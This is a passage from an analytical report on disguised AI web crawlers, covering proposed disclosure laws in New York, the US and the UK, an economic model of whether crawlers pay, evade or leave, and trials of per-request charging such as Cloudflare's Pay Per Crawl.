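Proposed laws in New York, the US Congress and the UK Parliament address that last problem. The table is based on the New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), the sponsor's text of the US House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), and, for the UK bill, Press Gazette's *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*.

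| | New York bill | US federal bill | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website or online service | UK websites |
| What a bot must disclose | Software, version, company and every possible use of the content | Identity, purpose and proposed uses of the content | Operator, contact details and purpose |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | Federal Trade Commission and states | The regulator Ofcom, and site owners through the courts |
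| Sanctions | Up to $15,000 a day per violation | Up to $53,000 per violation | Public notices, damages and orders to block offenders |
| Stage | Passed on 5 June 2026; awaiting signature in October | In committee after introduction on 23 July 2026 | Second reading due on 16 October 2026 |

The New York bill would prohibit operators from deploying an undisclosed bot only in ways that would burden a news source or cause it economic harm. The US federal bill has a similar condition, but it would separately forbid disguising a bot as a person for use with generative AI, whether or not the bot burdens the site.

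The New York bill also lets a news publisher obtain a subpoena, before any lawsuit, that orders an internet provider to identify a suspected violator. The bill's text does not give publishers a right to sue for damages, as *Web Scraping Digest* (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg, 2026) confirms, although *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that they could.

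It is unclear whether any of the three bills will become law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a different AI disclosure bill on 20 November, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might raise constitutional problems (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). Critics of New York's crawler bill make a similar complaint. More than 300 publishing executives lobbied Congress for the federal bill in September, according to Digiday. The UK bill comes from an opposition MP, Damian Hinds, and Tobitt judged it unlikely to pass without the government's support. The heads of eight national newspapers have asked the prime minister to back the bill.

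### The case for anonymous access

EFF argues that anonymity makes some valuable crawling possible. When The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favours its own brands in search results, its crawlers identified themselves as Firefox to see what ordinary shoppers see. Amazon could have blocked them or shown them something else if they had announced an investigation. Security researchers also use anonymous crawlers to look for threats. Facebook has shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation there, so others have reason to fear retaliation.

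A broader argument is that someone who publishes a page to the whole world doesn't normally get to ask who each reader is and why they are reading, and that copyright law already limits what readers may do with the text. Requiring crawlers to ask permission would also favour companies that built their indexes under the old rules, because those companies would keep their indexes. SerpApi (2026) calls open access to usable information the internet's founding principle. SerpApi profits from that principle, but the Internet Archive (2026), which doesn't sell scraping, also asked Hochul to veto the bill. It argues that the problem is excessive scraping, and that a law for news sites doesn't help Wikipedia.

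These arguments are strongest against the New York subpoena. Under the bill, a court clerk "shall" issue it on request. In a letter that EFF published, 18 civil society groups objected that a publisher needn't show any misconduct or injury first. The bill's definitions are also very broad, and "crawler", read literally, covers any software that accesses a website, including a person's browser. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, complains that the definitions would cover search indexing and security scanning, and that the bill doesn't require an operator to know it is breaking the law.

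However, the best-known examples are weaker evidence against the New York bill than EFF suggests. The Markup studied Amazon, which isn't a news source, so the bill wouldn't have applied. A small investigation might also fall outside the federal bill's first ban, since a few thousand requests hardly burden a large site. But an exposé could arguably burden the site's "commercial operation".

EFF's alternative is to use technical measures against overaggressive crawling without restricting anonymous access. But such measures need an identifiable client to target, and the traffic at SourceHut and LWN came from too many addresses to single one out. EFF is right that knowing a crawler's name doesn't reduce the load by itself, but it would let a site direct its defences at the right visitor.

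### Would the operators who hide obey?

A duty to disclose would probably change the behaviour of companies with a public name and assets to lose. For example, an attorney general could repeat Chen and colleagues' tagged-page test on Grok's fetcher and show that requests labelled as Safari came from xAI. Under the New York bill, the state would then have to argue that half a dozen requests burdened a news site or cost it money. The federal ban on posing as a human would be easier to apply.

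With browsing agents, it can be unclear who has deployed the bot. If, as Smith held, the user accesses Amazon and the Assistant is only a tool, Perplexity could argue that the user has the duty to disclose. Neither American bill directly resolves this question.

Investigators could test scraping vendors as TollBit did. An American penalty may be hard to collect from foreign vendors, such as Oxylabs in Lithuania, but easier to collect from their American customers. The federal bill applies to anyone who would "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot, which might cover an AI company that orders pages from a vendor. The New York wording is less likely to cover such a company because it applies only to an operator that deploys a stealth bot.

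Subpoenas would do much less against scrapers that use many home IP addresses. Suppose a New York newspaper were scraped the way Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism was. Many of the addresses could be abroad, where a New York subpoena has little force. An American internet provider could name the subscriber behind an address, but that subscriber may be a family whose cheap TV box relayed the traffic. The newspaper would then have to work out which proxy network had used the box and ask the network's owner for the customer's name. The owner might not know it, since at least one network, NetNut, sold access without meaningful checks.

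The penalties may also be too small, depending on what counts as one violation, which Martinez and colleagues find unclear in New York's bill. The bandwidth for that scrape's 1.75 million visits would have cost about $525. If the pages had been on sale at one cent each, an honest buyer would have paid $17,500, so hiding would have saved $16,975. If a day's scraping is one violation, New York's maximum of $15,000 is less than that saving, and a scraper certain of being caught would still profit. The federal maximum of $53,000 would make hiding unprofitable if the chance of paying it exceeded 32%. If each request is a separate violation, even a tiny chance of punishment would outweigh the saving.

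The disclosure requirement would also put operators who comply at a disadvantage unless enforcement caught a good share of the disguised crawlers. Sites can easily refuse or charge a crawler that states its company and purpose, while a competitor whose crawler still poses as Chrome gets the same pages and pays only for bandwidth.

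## What economic theory predicts for a charge on each request

A crawler has a financial reason to pay a charge for each page only if hiding would cost it more. Economists have long studied the same choice in taxation, and their models give a rough idea of how much a site can charge before crawlers hide instead of paying.

The case for charging goes back to *The Economics of Welfare*, by the British economist Pigou. Some activities harm people outside the transaction, who get nothing for it because of the "technical difficulty of enforcing compensation". Motorists, for instance, wear out roads that the public pays to repair. A government can tax such an activity, ideally by an amount equal to the harm. Pigou's example is Britain's petrol duty and motor licence tax, which paid for roads, though he thought they applied the principle very incompletely. Crawling is similar because an AI company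 sells answers to its customers while the websites it crawls bear part of the cost.

A charge that covered only the server's computing would be tiny. Kernel.org needs 0.68 seconds of processor time to produce a page of code history, which at one cent per processor-hour costs 0.19 cents per thousand pages. *Bajillion* (2026) proposes a way to settle payments as small as $0.000001, about half the cost of one such page. This computing estimate leaves out bandwidth, outages and the days that administrators spend on countermeasures. But publishers usually want far more than their costs, because they are selling articles, so a crawler gains more by evading their charge than by evading one that only covered costs.

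Coase challenged Pigou's approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would agree on the cheapest remedy without a tax, and that the cheapest remedy is sometimes a change by the harmed party. A website can't bargain with a crawler it can't identify. His point about remedies is more useful here, because some sites can make crawlers cheaper to serve.

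### The choice to pay, evade or leave

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. In the model, which Sandmo later summarised in *An Evasive Topic*, a taxpayer has income that the tax office can't see and decides how much to report. Reported income is taxed at a rate *t*. The taxpayer pays nothing on hidden income unless the tax office discovers it, which happens with probability *p*, and then pays a higher penalty rate, *θ*. Hiding some income is worthwhile if *t* > *pθ*. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, this is true whenever the chance of discovery is below one half.

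Sandmo gives several reasons why fewer people cheat on their taxes than the model seems to predict. Tax offices audit well under a tenth of taxpayers, which in the model suggests that nearly everyone would cheat. But employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who hides them is almost certain to be caught. People may also overestimate the chance of an audit, fear disgrace or have a conscience. Crawling has no equivalent of the employer's report. A proxy service may know who its customers are, but it doesn't identify them to the websites they visit.

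A crawler's operator also has a third option, which is to do without the page. Let *c* be the site's charge per page and *v* the page's value to the operator. Let *e* be the evasion cost per page, which is mostly the price of home-connection bandwidth, *q* the chance that someone identifies the operator, and *F* the operator's loss per page in that case, including fines, legal costs and lost business. Paying leaves the operator with *v* − *c*, evading leaves *v* − (*e* + *qF*) on average, and leaving brings nothing. The operator therefore

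- pays if *c* is no more than both *v* and *e* + *qF*
- evades if *e* + *qF* is below both *c* and *v*
- leaves in all other cases.

If a page is worth more to the operator than it costs to evade the charge, the highest charge the operator will pay instead of evading is about *e* + *qF*, however valuable the page is. When evasion itself costs nothing, this limit matches the taxpayer's condition, with *c* in place of *t* and *qF* in place of *pθ*.

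In this model, the operator cares only about the average outcome and gets the page even if someone identifies the crawler. A cautious operator would act as if *qF* were higher. As with taxpayers, the operator's belief about *q* matters more than its true value. A site can raise *e* by making disguised requests fail more often, although proof-of-work raises it very little.

### Two operators facing the same price

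Suppose an anonymous scraping vendor and a large AI company each want a million pages from a site, and either could fetch them through home connections for 30 cents per thousand. The vendor resells pages at $1 per thousand. If identified, it would have to abandon a brand name and some accounts, at a loss of $1,000. The company values each page at 2 cents and, if identified, would lose $500,000 in legal costs and business. Both loss figures are illustrative.

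| Per page | Anonymous vendor | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion cost, *e* | 0.03 cents | 0.03 cents |
| Chance of identification, *q* | 1% | 10% |
| Loss if identified, *F* | 0.1 cents | 50 cents |
| Expected cost of evading, *e* + *qF* | 0.031 cents | 5.03 cents |
| Value of the page, *v* | 0.1 cents | 2 cents |
| Response to a charge of 0.02 cents | Pays | Pays |
| Response to a charge of 1 cent | Evades | Pays |
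| Response to a charge of 3 cents | Evades | Leaves |

The most the vendor will pay is barely above the price of bandwidth, and a one-cent charge is 32 times that maximum. Even if the site could block it perfectly, the vendor would leave rather than pay one cent, because it earns only 0.1 cents from each page. So the site doesn't lose a one-cent sale when the vendor takes a page, although it still does the work of serving it. The vendor could afford one cent if its customers covered it, which is more likely if rival vendors can't evade the charge.

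The large company pays a charge of one cent per page and leaves the site at three cents. It evades neither charge because exposure would cost it too much. That deterrent weakens as the company takes more pages, unless the penalty grows with the number of pages. A loss of $500,000 spread over 100 million pages is half a cent per page. The ceiling on what the company would pay rather than evade then falls to 0.08 cents, so it would evade a one-cent charge. A bigger crawl is probably easier to notice, but even certain exposure would raise the ceiling only to 0.53 cents.

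The company can also buy the pages from the vendor for 0.1 cents each. If exposure as a buyer would cost it the same $500,000, buying a million pages from the vendor is cheaper than paying the site one cent each as long as the chance of exposure is below 1.8%. Court rulings on whether buyers are liable therefore affect what a site can charge, even if nobody sues this particular buyer.

### What the published models leave out

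Recent formal models of the market generally give crawlers no way to evade. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) considers ad-funded sites visited by AI agents, which are worthless to advertisers. A site can do nothing, block the agents or charge them a toll. The agent's developer chooses between paying the toll, using an inferior source and failing the user's task. Hasan proves that charging earns the site more than blocking or doing nothing.

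The proof assumes that the charge doesn't reduce the site's traffic and that the developer can't disguise the agent as a person. It also assumes that advertisers can't tell agents from people, which is hard to reconcile with the site being able to bill every agent.

In Hasan's model, charging still beats doing nothing when evasion limits the toll a site can collect, but the site gains less. The cost of collecting a toll rises with the square of the toll, so a site limited to a fraction *x* of its best toll keeps 2*x* − *x*² of the gain. At a tenth of its best toll, it keeps 19%. This is still better than doing nothing only because the model has no fixed cost of running a billing system. Hasan also proposes a Pigouvian fee on each task that a user delegates to an agent, and whoever collected that fee would also have to recognise the agents.

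Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, treats the pages that crawlers can reach as a shared resource, which publishers stop replenishing as AI answers replace visits to their sites. A publisher can block crawlers and earn money from subscriptions and licences instead, but blocking has a fixed cost that is the same for every publisher. The best publishers block first because their work earns more from subscriptions and licences than other publishers' work does. If AI answers replace too many visits, new pages no longer make up for old ones going out of date, and eventually no open pages are left. Peyronnet considers charging for crawls as one remedy.

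This model assumes that closing a site keeps crawlers out. Publishers begin to close their sites when AI answers capture a share 1 − (*ω* − *κ*) / *r* of their pages' value, where *r* is revenue from visits per unit of quality, *ω* is the equivalent revenue from subscriptions and licences, and *κ* is the cost of blocking. With *r* = 1, *ω* = 0.6 and *κ* = 0.1, they begin at 50%. If disguised crawlers copy the closed pages anyway, a licence is worth less. If that reduced *ω* to 0.4, publishers would not begin to close until the share reached 70%, and more of them would stay open only because closing had become less profitable.

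A site that drives crawlers away can also lose readers. Peyronnet cites evidence that large publishers that block AI crawlers lose visits. About three quarters of the publishers studied in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. A charge that makes AI companies leave could reduce visits in the same way, so a publisher's best price may be lower than the highest one it can collect.

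### One price or many

Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, tested how much a publisher gains by charging different prices for different pages. They used 8,939 articles from the German technology site HardwareLuxx. Nobody was paying to crawl the site, so they set each article's value at 0.4 cents for every AI crawler visit it had received in 30 days. The median value was 2 cents. They simulated 80,451 requests from buyers, who bought an article whenever its price was no higher than its value to them.

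| Pricing method | Revenue from test articles |
|---|---|
| One price of 5.5 cents | $160 |
| 2.8 cents for news, 26.3 cents for reviews | $179 |
| A price for each of eight editorial categories | $189 |
| Prices based on the articles' text | $264 |

The text-based method, which earned 65% more than the single price, starts by trying several prices on a group of articles. A language model then reads some articles that sold at high prices and some that sold at low prices, and proposes a feature that separates them, such as coverage of high-end graphics cards. The program splits the group by that feature and keeps the split only if the two parts have different best prices.

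Buyers in Archer and colleagues' study either pay or leave. If they could also evade the charge, even the single price of 5.5 cents would be above the large company's ceiling in the earlier example and about 177 times the vendor's ceiling. The least valuable article in the data was worth about 0.4 cents. If evasion costs less than that, the publisher does best by charging just under the evasion cost for every article, and varying the price earns nothing extra. With a higher ceiling, the publisher keeps some of the gain from varying the price, but it has to cut its highest prices first.

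Archer and colleagues suggest that publishers could also charge different crawlers different prices. OpenAI's search crawler sent 73% of its requests to reviews, compared with 15% for its training crawler, so reviews may be worth more to the search crawler. But if OpenAI had to pay more for reviews under one crawler's name, it could fetch them under the other's. Archer and colleagues reply in effect that AI systems identify themselves to enter a gated site, but that applies only to systems that use the gate.

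### How the bill can shrink while the load does not

Suppose ten companies each copy the same 100,000 pages under their own names, and the site then starts to charge. This table shows what happens if all ten respond in the same way, and it leaves out failed attempts.

| What the companies do | Requests billed | Requests served |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Split requests to stay within a free allowance | 0 | 1,000,000 |
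| Switch to undeclared crawlers | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Buy from a vendor that fetches every order afresh | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Buy from a vendor that crawls once and resells copies | 0 | 100,000 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

The charge base (the requests that the site can count and attribute) falls to zero in every case but the first. The load on the server may stay the same or disappear, so an operator who tracks only the site's income can't tell complete evasion from complete deterrence.

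When ten buyers share a single crawl, the load falls by 90%. That is a success if the charge is meant to cover the cost of serving pages, just as a fuel tax succeeds when people share cars. But a publisher that wanted payment for its articles has lost all ten customers.

A site can offer the shared copy itself, as Wikipedia does. The programmer Willison sees "no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia page by page. A charge would give crawler operators a reason to look for these copies. At 0.01 cents a page, crawling kernel.org's 1.48 million pages of code changes would cost $148, while downloading the whole history as intended takes only a few requests. That price is also below the anonymous vendor's ceiling, so even an operator with little fear of exposure would have no reason to hide.

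### Why a request is a poor measure of cost

A charge per request, like a petrol duty, falls on something that is easy to measure but only loosely related to the harm. Large websites keep copies of popular pages in caches, which are fast stores close to their readers, and get other pages from a central data centre. Wikimedia told an IETF meeting in 2025 that caches often handle people's requests, while crawlers also visit unpopular pages and so reach the central data centre more often. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same kinds of visit, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

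Human visits can also be expensive to serve. When the Vatican announced Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, many readers rushed to an article that editors were constantly updating, so the cached copies kept going out of date. The cost of a request depends on whether the cache holds a current copy, which the visitor can't know.

A crawler's requests can also slow down other users' requests. *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* (Wildani and Ahmad, Cloudflare, April 2026) explains how, based on work with researchers at ETH Zurich. A full cache usually discards whichever page has gone longest without a request. When a crawler requests thousands of obscure pages, they replace pages that people want, and the next reader has to wait for a new copy. In a simulation of AI agents that search repeatedly to improve an answer, typically 70% to 100% of what they fetched in each round was new, so caching earlier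 pages helped little.

The cache at one point in Cloudflare's network could answer a clearly smaller share of requests with AI crawlers included than without them, though Wildani and Ahmad call the effect "relatively limited" so far. They could exclude only the crawlers they had identified, so the comparison may understate the effect of AI traffic.

Coase's argument suggests that the site may be able to fix part of the problem itself. *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper behind Cloudflare's article, calls for caches that suit AI traffic. Early experiments indicate that changing how a cache chooses which pages to discard could let it serve readers as well with AI crawlers as without them. Unlike a charge, this change also works on disguised crawlers. Wildani and Ahmad's longer-term plan is a separate, slower cache for AI traffic,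 which, like a charge, would require the site to recognise that traffic.

A site could match its charge more closely to its costs by raising it for uncached pages or at busy times. But these prices would often conflict with prices based on value. The pages that crawlers request most are worth the most by Archer and colleagues' measure, but they are also the most likely to be cached. An obscure page may be worth little and cost a lot to serve.

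The number of requests is also a poor measure of value. Cloudflare found that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate fetches pages that haven't changed, according to PPC Land. In July 2026, Cloudflare began testing payment for each use instead of each crawl, partly because one crawl can feed many answers. Only the company producing the answers can count those uses, so a publisher would have to trust that company's count. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that an agent should owe whatever the person it represents would owe. To apply that rule, a site would need to know the agent's purpose as well as its identity.

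### Four predictions for trials

The pay, evade or leave model makes four predictions that a trial of charging could test.

1. Companies that crawl under their own names will make nearly all the payments. Anonymous vendors will pay only if the charge is below their cost of evasion, roughly 30 cents to $1.50 per thousand pages at current prices. If many of them willingly paid a cent per page, the model would be wrong about how easily they can hide.

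2. When a charge exceeds the ceiling, billed requests will fall by more than total requests, because some of the traffic will return in disguise. A site could test this by charging crawlers for a random half of its pages. Human readers pay nothing on either half, so extra visits from apparent browsers to the charged half would suggest evasion. The test would miss a company that switched to disguised crawlers for the whole site.

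3. If each client gets a free allowance, many clients will stop just below it. Lowering the allowance should move that cluster down with it, whereas readers who happen to open only a few pages would have no reason to change their habits.

4. Sites that are hard to enter without permission, such as those with a login or a paywall that the server applies before sending the page, will be able to collect higher charges than open sites. They will also gain more by varying prices from page to page. On an open site with cheap evasion, a flat price should earn almost as much.

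## Trials of charging crawlers for each request

Cloudflare opened Pay Per Crawl, the best-known trial of charging crawlers for each request, in July 2025. It was still a closed beta in December 2026, and site owners had to ask to join, according to WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026).

### How a crawler buys a page

Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains that a site owner can let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. An owner who charges sets a price per page. At launch the price had to be the same across the site, but owners can now vary it and make some pages free, such as the homepage.

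Suppose the price is 0.2 cents and a crawler requests an article without offering to pay. Cloudflare replies with status code 402 and states the price. If the crawler accepts, it repeats the request with an added line agreeing to pay exactly 0.2 cents, and Cloudflare sends the article. A crawler can avoid this first exchange by stating a maximum price in its original request. If its maximum is 0.5 cents, it gets the article and pays 0.2 cents, but if its maximum is 0.1 cents, it gets a 402.

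Cloudflare records a charge only when a crawler has proved its identity, agreed to pay and received the page. It then adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. Operators in the beta pay a single bill at the end of each day, according to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* (2025).

An owner can also choose "charge" for a crawler whose operator has no payment account. That crawler gets a 402 response however much its operator is willing to pay, so the setting in effect blocks it.

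Cloudflare charges for a request only after the site's firewall and bot detection have examined it. A disguised crawler is therefore never charged. If the bot detection catches the crawler, it is blocked. Otherwise, it gets the page free, as a reader would.

### What a signature proves

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl requires crawlers to use Web Bot Auth, the cryptographic identification method that an IETF working group is developing. If Cloudflare identified customers by user-agent string instead, anyone could run up a bill in OpenAI's name. With Web Bot Auth, the crawler's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on a website. The crawler signs each request with the private key, and Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

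The signature covers the name of the site the crawler is visiting, so a dishonest site can't copy it and use it elsewhere. It also includes a random value and an expiry time, which is an hour after signing in Cloudflare's example. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025), the crawler has also had to sign its price offer since December 2025. This stops anyone from altering the offer in transit or reusing an old one at a different price.

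These measures protect honest crawlers from impostors by verifying who sent a signed request, but they can't make an unwilling crawler sign. An unsigned request could come from a crawler or a person, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either. An operator that doesn't want to pay can therefore leave out the signature and use Chrome's user-agent string. A site that refused every unsigned request would turn away its readers, unless it gave them another way in, such as a login.

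### Who pays, for what, and what makes them pay

TollBit runs a paywall that charges AI bots and agents by usage, according to Search Engine Journal's *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You*. Akamai, which like Cloudflare relays traffic for websites, has connected TollBit's paywall to its own network. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and other web companies backed in September 2025, lets a site publish licence terms that software can read. The terms can include a fee per crawl or per answer, but publishing them doesn't stop anyone from fetching a page.

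x402 is a payment standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A server answers a request with a 402 and payment instructions. The client repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the value of a currency such as the dollar. A third company checks the authorisation and transfers the money, and the server sends the page. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added x402 charging to its firewall in June 2026. Cloudflare announced its own x402 product a few weeks later, and Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, say that it can charge for web pages, datasets and software services.

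In September 2026, the independent researcher Rajarshi Chowdhury proposed *terms.txt*, which combines a price list with signed requests. A site publishes a file that sets a rule for each section and each crawling purpose. In Chowdhury's example, search crawlers read articles free, while crawlers that collect training data pay 0.2 cents per request. The crawler signs a statement of its purpose, and the site returns a signed receipt. A site can do this on its own server, without routing traffic through a company such as Cloudflare. Chowdhury measured an extra 0.65 milliseconds for a paid request, about a thousandth of the time kernel.org needs to produce a page of code history.

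| Scheme | Who pays | For what | What enforces payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | Registered crawlers that sign their requests | Each page delivered | Cloudflare withholds the page |
| TollBit | AI bots and agents | Access, on usage-based terms | A paywall for bots |
| Really Simple Licensing | Companies that accept the licence | Whatever the licence specifies | The licence, unless another system withholds the page |
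| x402 | Any client with a digital wallet | Each request that the site prices | The server withholds the page |
| *terms.txt* | Crawlers and agents that sign their requests | Each request, priced by section and purpose | The site's own server withholds the page |

x402 looks like the best answer to anonymous crawlers, since a site that has the money doesn't need to know who sent it. But the site still has to decide whom to charge. If it charges everyone, readers pay too. If it exempts readers, it has to recognise them, and a disguised crawler can claim the exemption.

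Search Engine Journal's *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* describes a small trial that one site owner began in August 2026. The site requests a cent from every visitor to one article, though people can press a button to preview the article free. The owner also wrote a version, not yet in use, that charges only visitors that identify themselves as GPTBot, ClaudeBot or another known AI crawler. A crawler could avoid that charge by changing the one line of text that identifies it.

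Anonymous payment also complicates accounting. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer who asks whom to invoice for a stablecoin payment from an unknown client and how much value added tax to charge. Neither AWS nor Cloudflare had an answer in July.

Chowdhury accepts that no scheme of this kind can force a client to sign, and would instead reward signing by limiting paid pages, receipts and access on behalf of a subscriber to signed requests. This would attract an AI company that wants to use its customers' newspaper subscriptions, but it offers little to a vendor that can already get the article through a home connection. A signature also can't prove that a stated purpose is true. A company that signs as a search crawler could still use the pages for training, though the site would have a signed record of what the company promised.

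### What crawlers have paid

There are no public figures for how much money Pay Per Crawl has raised, how many crawlers pay or how many sites charge them. WotWP points out that a site owner therefore has no revenue figures to weigh against the visibility the site might lose by charging. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* reports that Cloudflare's dashboard shows how often charges occurred but not the balance a site has earned, so even participants may have to ask for theirs.

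The only official price for Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl is the minimum, 0.1 cents per page. Cloudflare's launch publicity listed many companies, including Time and Universal Music, as supporters of permission-based crawling in general, so the list doesn't show which companies use Pay Per Crawl.

In August 2025, Allen, Kini and Whiteside reported in *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* that Cloudflare customers already sent more than a billion 402 responses a day. A 402 is a refusal, so the total doesn't show that sites could earn the $1 million a day that a billion paid pages would bring in at the minimum price. A crawler that tries the same page ten times gets ten 402s, and many 402s come from sites that aren't in the Pay Per Crawl beta. From August 2025, any paying Cloudflare customer could block a crawler with a 402 and a message, such as an email address for licensing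 enquiries.

*Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), the company's own one-year review, gives no revenue figure for Pay Per Crawl. It cites more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 as evidence that a market for content has emerged. That count starts two years before Pay Per Crawl, and most such agreements are individual deals, which a company can negotiate without any charge per page.

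In late 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told investors that OpenAI was paying for hints about which web pages had changed, so that its crawler could skip the rest. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* reports that he gave no amount. This shows that a large AI company will pay for a service related to crawling, but the service OpenAI buys from Cloudflare helps it crawl less.

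Site owners also can't easily charge Google per request. They can set a price for Googlebot, but Search Engine Journal notes that Google gradually drops pages from its search results if they return 402 (Payment Required) or most other codes in the 400 range. According to Weiss and colleagues, Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic, so few publishers could risk charging it.

### Stack Overflow's missing bots

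Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, makes the most detailed claim about how crawlers react to charging. It reports that when it turned on Pay Per Crawl, some bots it had previously refused with a 403 "simply stopped sending traffic" (Stack Overflow, 2026). It lists this among the benefits of charging, under reduced scraping.

Stack Overflow's statement doesn't show that the bots stopped to avoid paying, because any operator without a payment account had no way to pay. It also doesn't show what the bots were for, because a bot's purpose can't be inferred from the fact that it stopped. Godberry Studios later drew both conclusions, writing that the bots stopped "rather than paying" and calling this a clean way to separate training crawlers from search crawlers, whose operators it describes as more willing to pay.

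The change's effect is surprising because neither a 403 nor a 402 gives the crawler a page. Some crawlers may retry after a 403 but give up after a less familiar code. An operator may have noticed the new response and stopped crawling, or the crawl may have been about to end anyway. Any of these would reduce the load on Stack Overflow's servers.

But the operator may have sent another crawler in disguise to avoid the charge. In a log of declared crawlers, this looks the same as leaving, because the crawler's name disappears either way. The site would have to look for the missing requests among those that appear to come from readers. Cloudflare's test of Perplexity and algernon's experience with rate-limited bots make such evasion plausible. Scrapers had already adapted to the defences that Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, published in 2010.

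The crawl-to-refer ratio, a common measure of fairness, also misses undeclared crawlers. It is the number of pages that a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends back. Chowdhury suggests that *terms.txt* has failed if sites adopt it and see no change in this ratio or in operators' behaviour after a year. But a company that crawls 1,000 pages per visitor could move 900 of them to an undeclared crawler. Its measured ratio would fall from 1,000 to 100, and the scheme would appear to have succeeded.

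### A trial that could tell leaving from hiding

The test proposed earlier, charging crawlers for a random half of a site's pages, could separate crawlers that leave from those that hide. Suppose a large site has 100 sections with similar numbers of crawler and reader visits, and charges only declared crawlers, in a random 50 of them. These invented figures show the pages fetched in an average section each week:

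| Visitors | Charged, before | Charged, after | Free, before | Free, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared crawlers | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Apparent browsers | 40,000 | 90,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |

In the charged sections, declared crawlers take 90,000 fewer pages. Visits from apparent browsers rise by 50,000, but they rise by 5,000 in the free sections too, so the charge accounts for only 45,000 of the increase. In general,

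share that hid = (extra rise in apparent-browser pages) / (extra fall in declared-crawler pages)

Here that is 45,000 / 90,000, or one half. A log of declared crawlers would show only that 90% of their traffic had gone.

The site should count distinct pages rather than requests, because a disguised fetcher may request one page several times, as xAI's did. It doesn't need to identify individual visitors as bots. If the weekly change in apparent-browser traffic typically varies by 4,000 pages from section to section, the difference between the averages of two groups of 50 sections has a standard error of 800. An increase of 1,600 pages per section would be distinguishable from chance, even though it is under 2% of the declared traffic.

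Stack Overflow's experience suggests adding a third group of sections where declared crawlers receive a 403. If traffic behaves the same way there as under the charge, crawlers are responding to the refusal, not the price. Charging 0.1 cents in some sections and one cent in others would show how many crawlers pay at each price. Crawlers whose operators have no payment account should be excluded or analysed separately.

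The trial would have to randomise whole sites to detect an operator that disguises its crawler across a whole site. Cloudflare is well placed to do this because it relays traffic for so many sites and already runs the billing. It could ask a few hundred similar sites to accept a random start date for charging, then compare those that had started with those still waiting. An operator could in theory disguise its crawler on every site at once, but it would then lose the access it has under its own name to sites that welcome it.

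Server logs also can't show when an AI company has switched to buying pages from a vendor that already holds copies. To detect this, the trial could use the method from *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. Each section would include a decoy page that gives every visitor a different invented detail. If a company's crawler stops paying but its chatbot later repeats a detail that only an apparent Chrome browser received, the company obtained the text by another route. The decoys would have to be new, because many chatbots keep old copies of pages for months. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the company sent the disguised visitor itself or bought the text from someone who did.

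### From payment per crawl to payment per use

On 1 July 2026, exactly a year after launching Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare announced that it would begin to turn the program into Pay Per Use. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it.

Cloudflare found that more than half of the crawling by legitimate bots refetches unchanged pages, so sites that charge per request may earn much of their income from unnecessary fetches. A site that sells a million fetches a month at 0.1 cents each earns $1,000. If half of those fetches are unnecessary and hints from Cloudflare eliminate them, the site's work and income both fall by half. That would suit a site like kernel.org, which mainly wants less traffic, but a newspaper would lose $500 a month even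 though AI companies use its articles as much as before.

Two companies tried different versions of per-request charging. Ceramic.ai pays publishers who join its programme when their pages appear in its search results. You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as needed. PPC Land noted that neither company had disclosed its prices.

Cloudflare's Stephanie Cohen told Press Gazette in *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals* that the company had started with crawls because they were easiest to measure. She expects crawling to match use more closely over time, since nobody is likely to keep crawling pages they don't use. This seems plausible if crawling costs money, but the repeated fetching of unchanged pages shows that crawling can differ widely from use while it is free.

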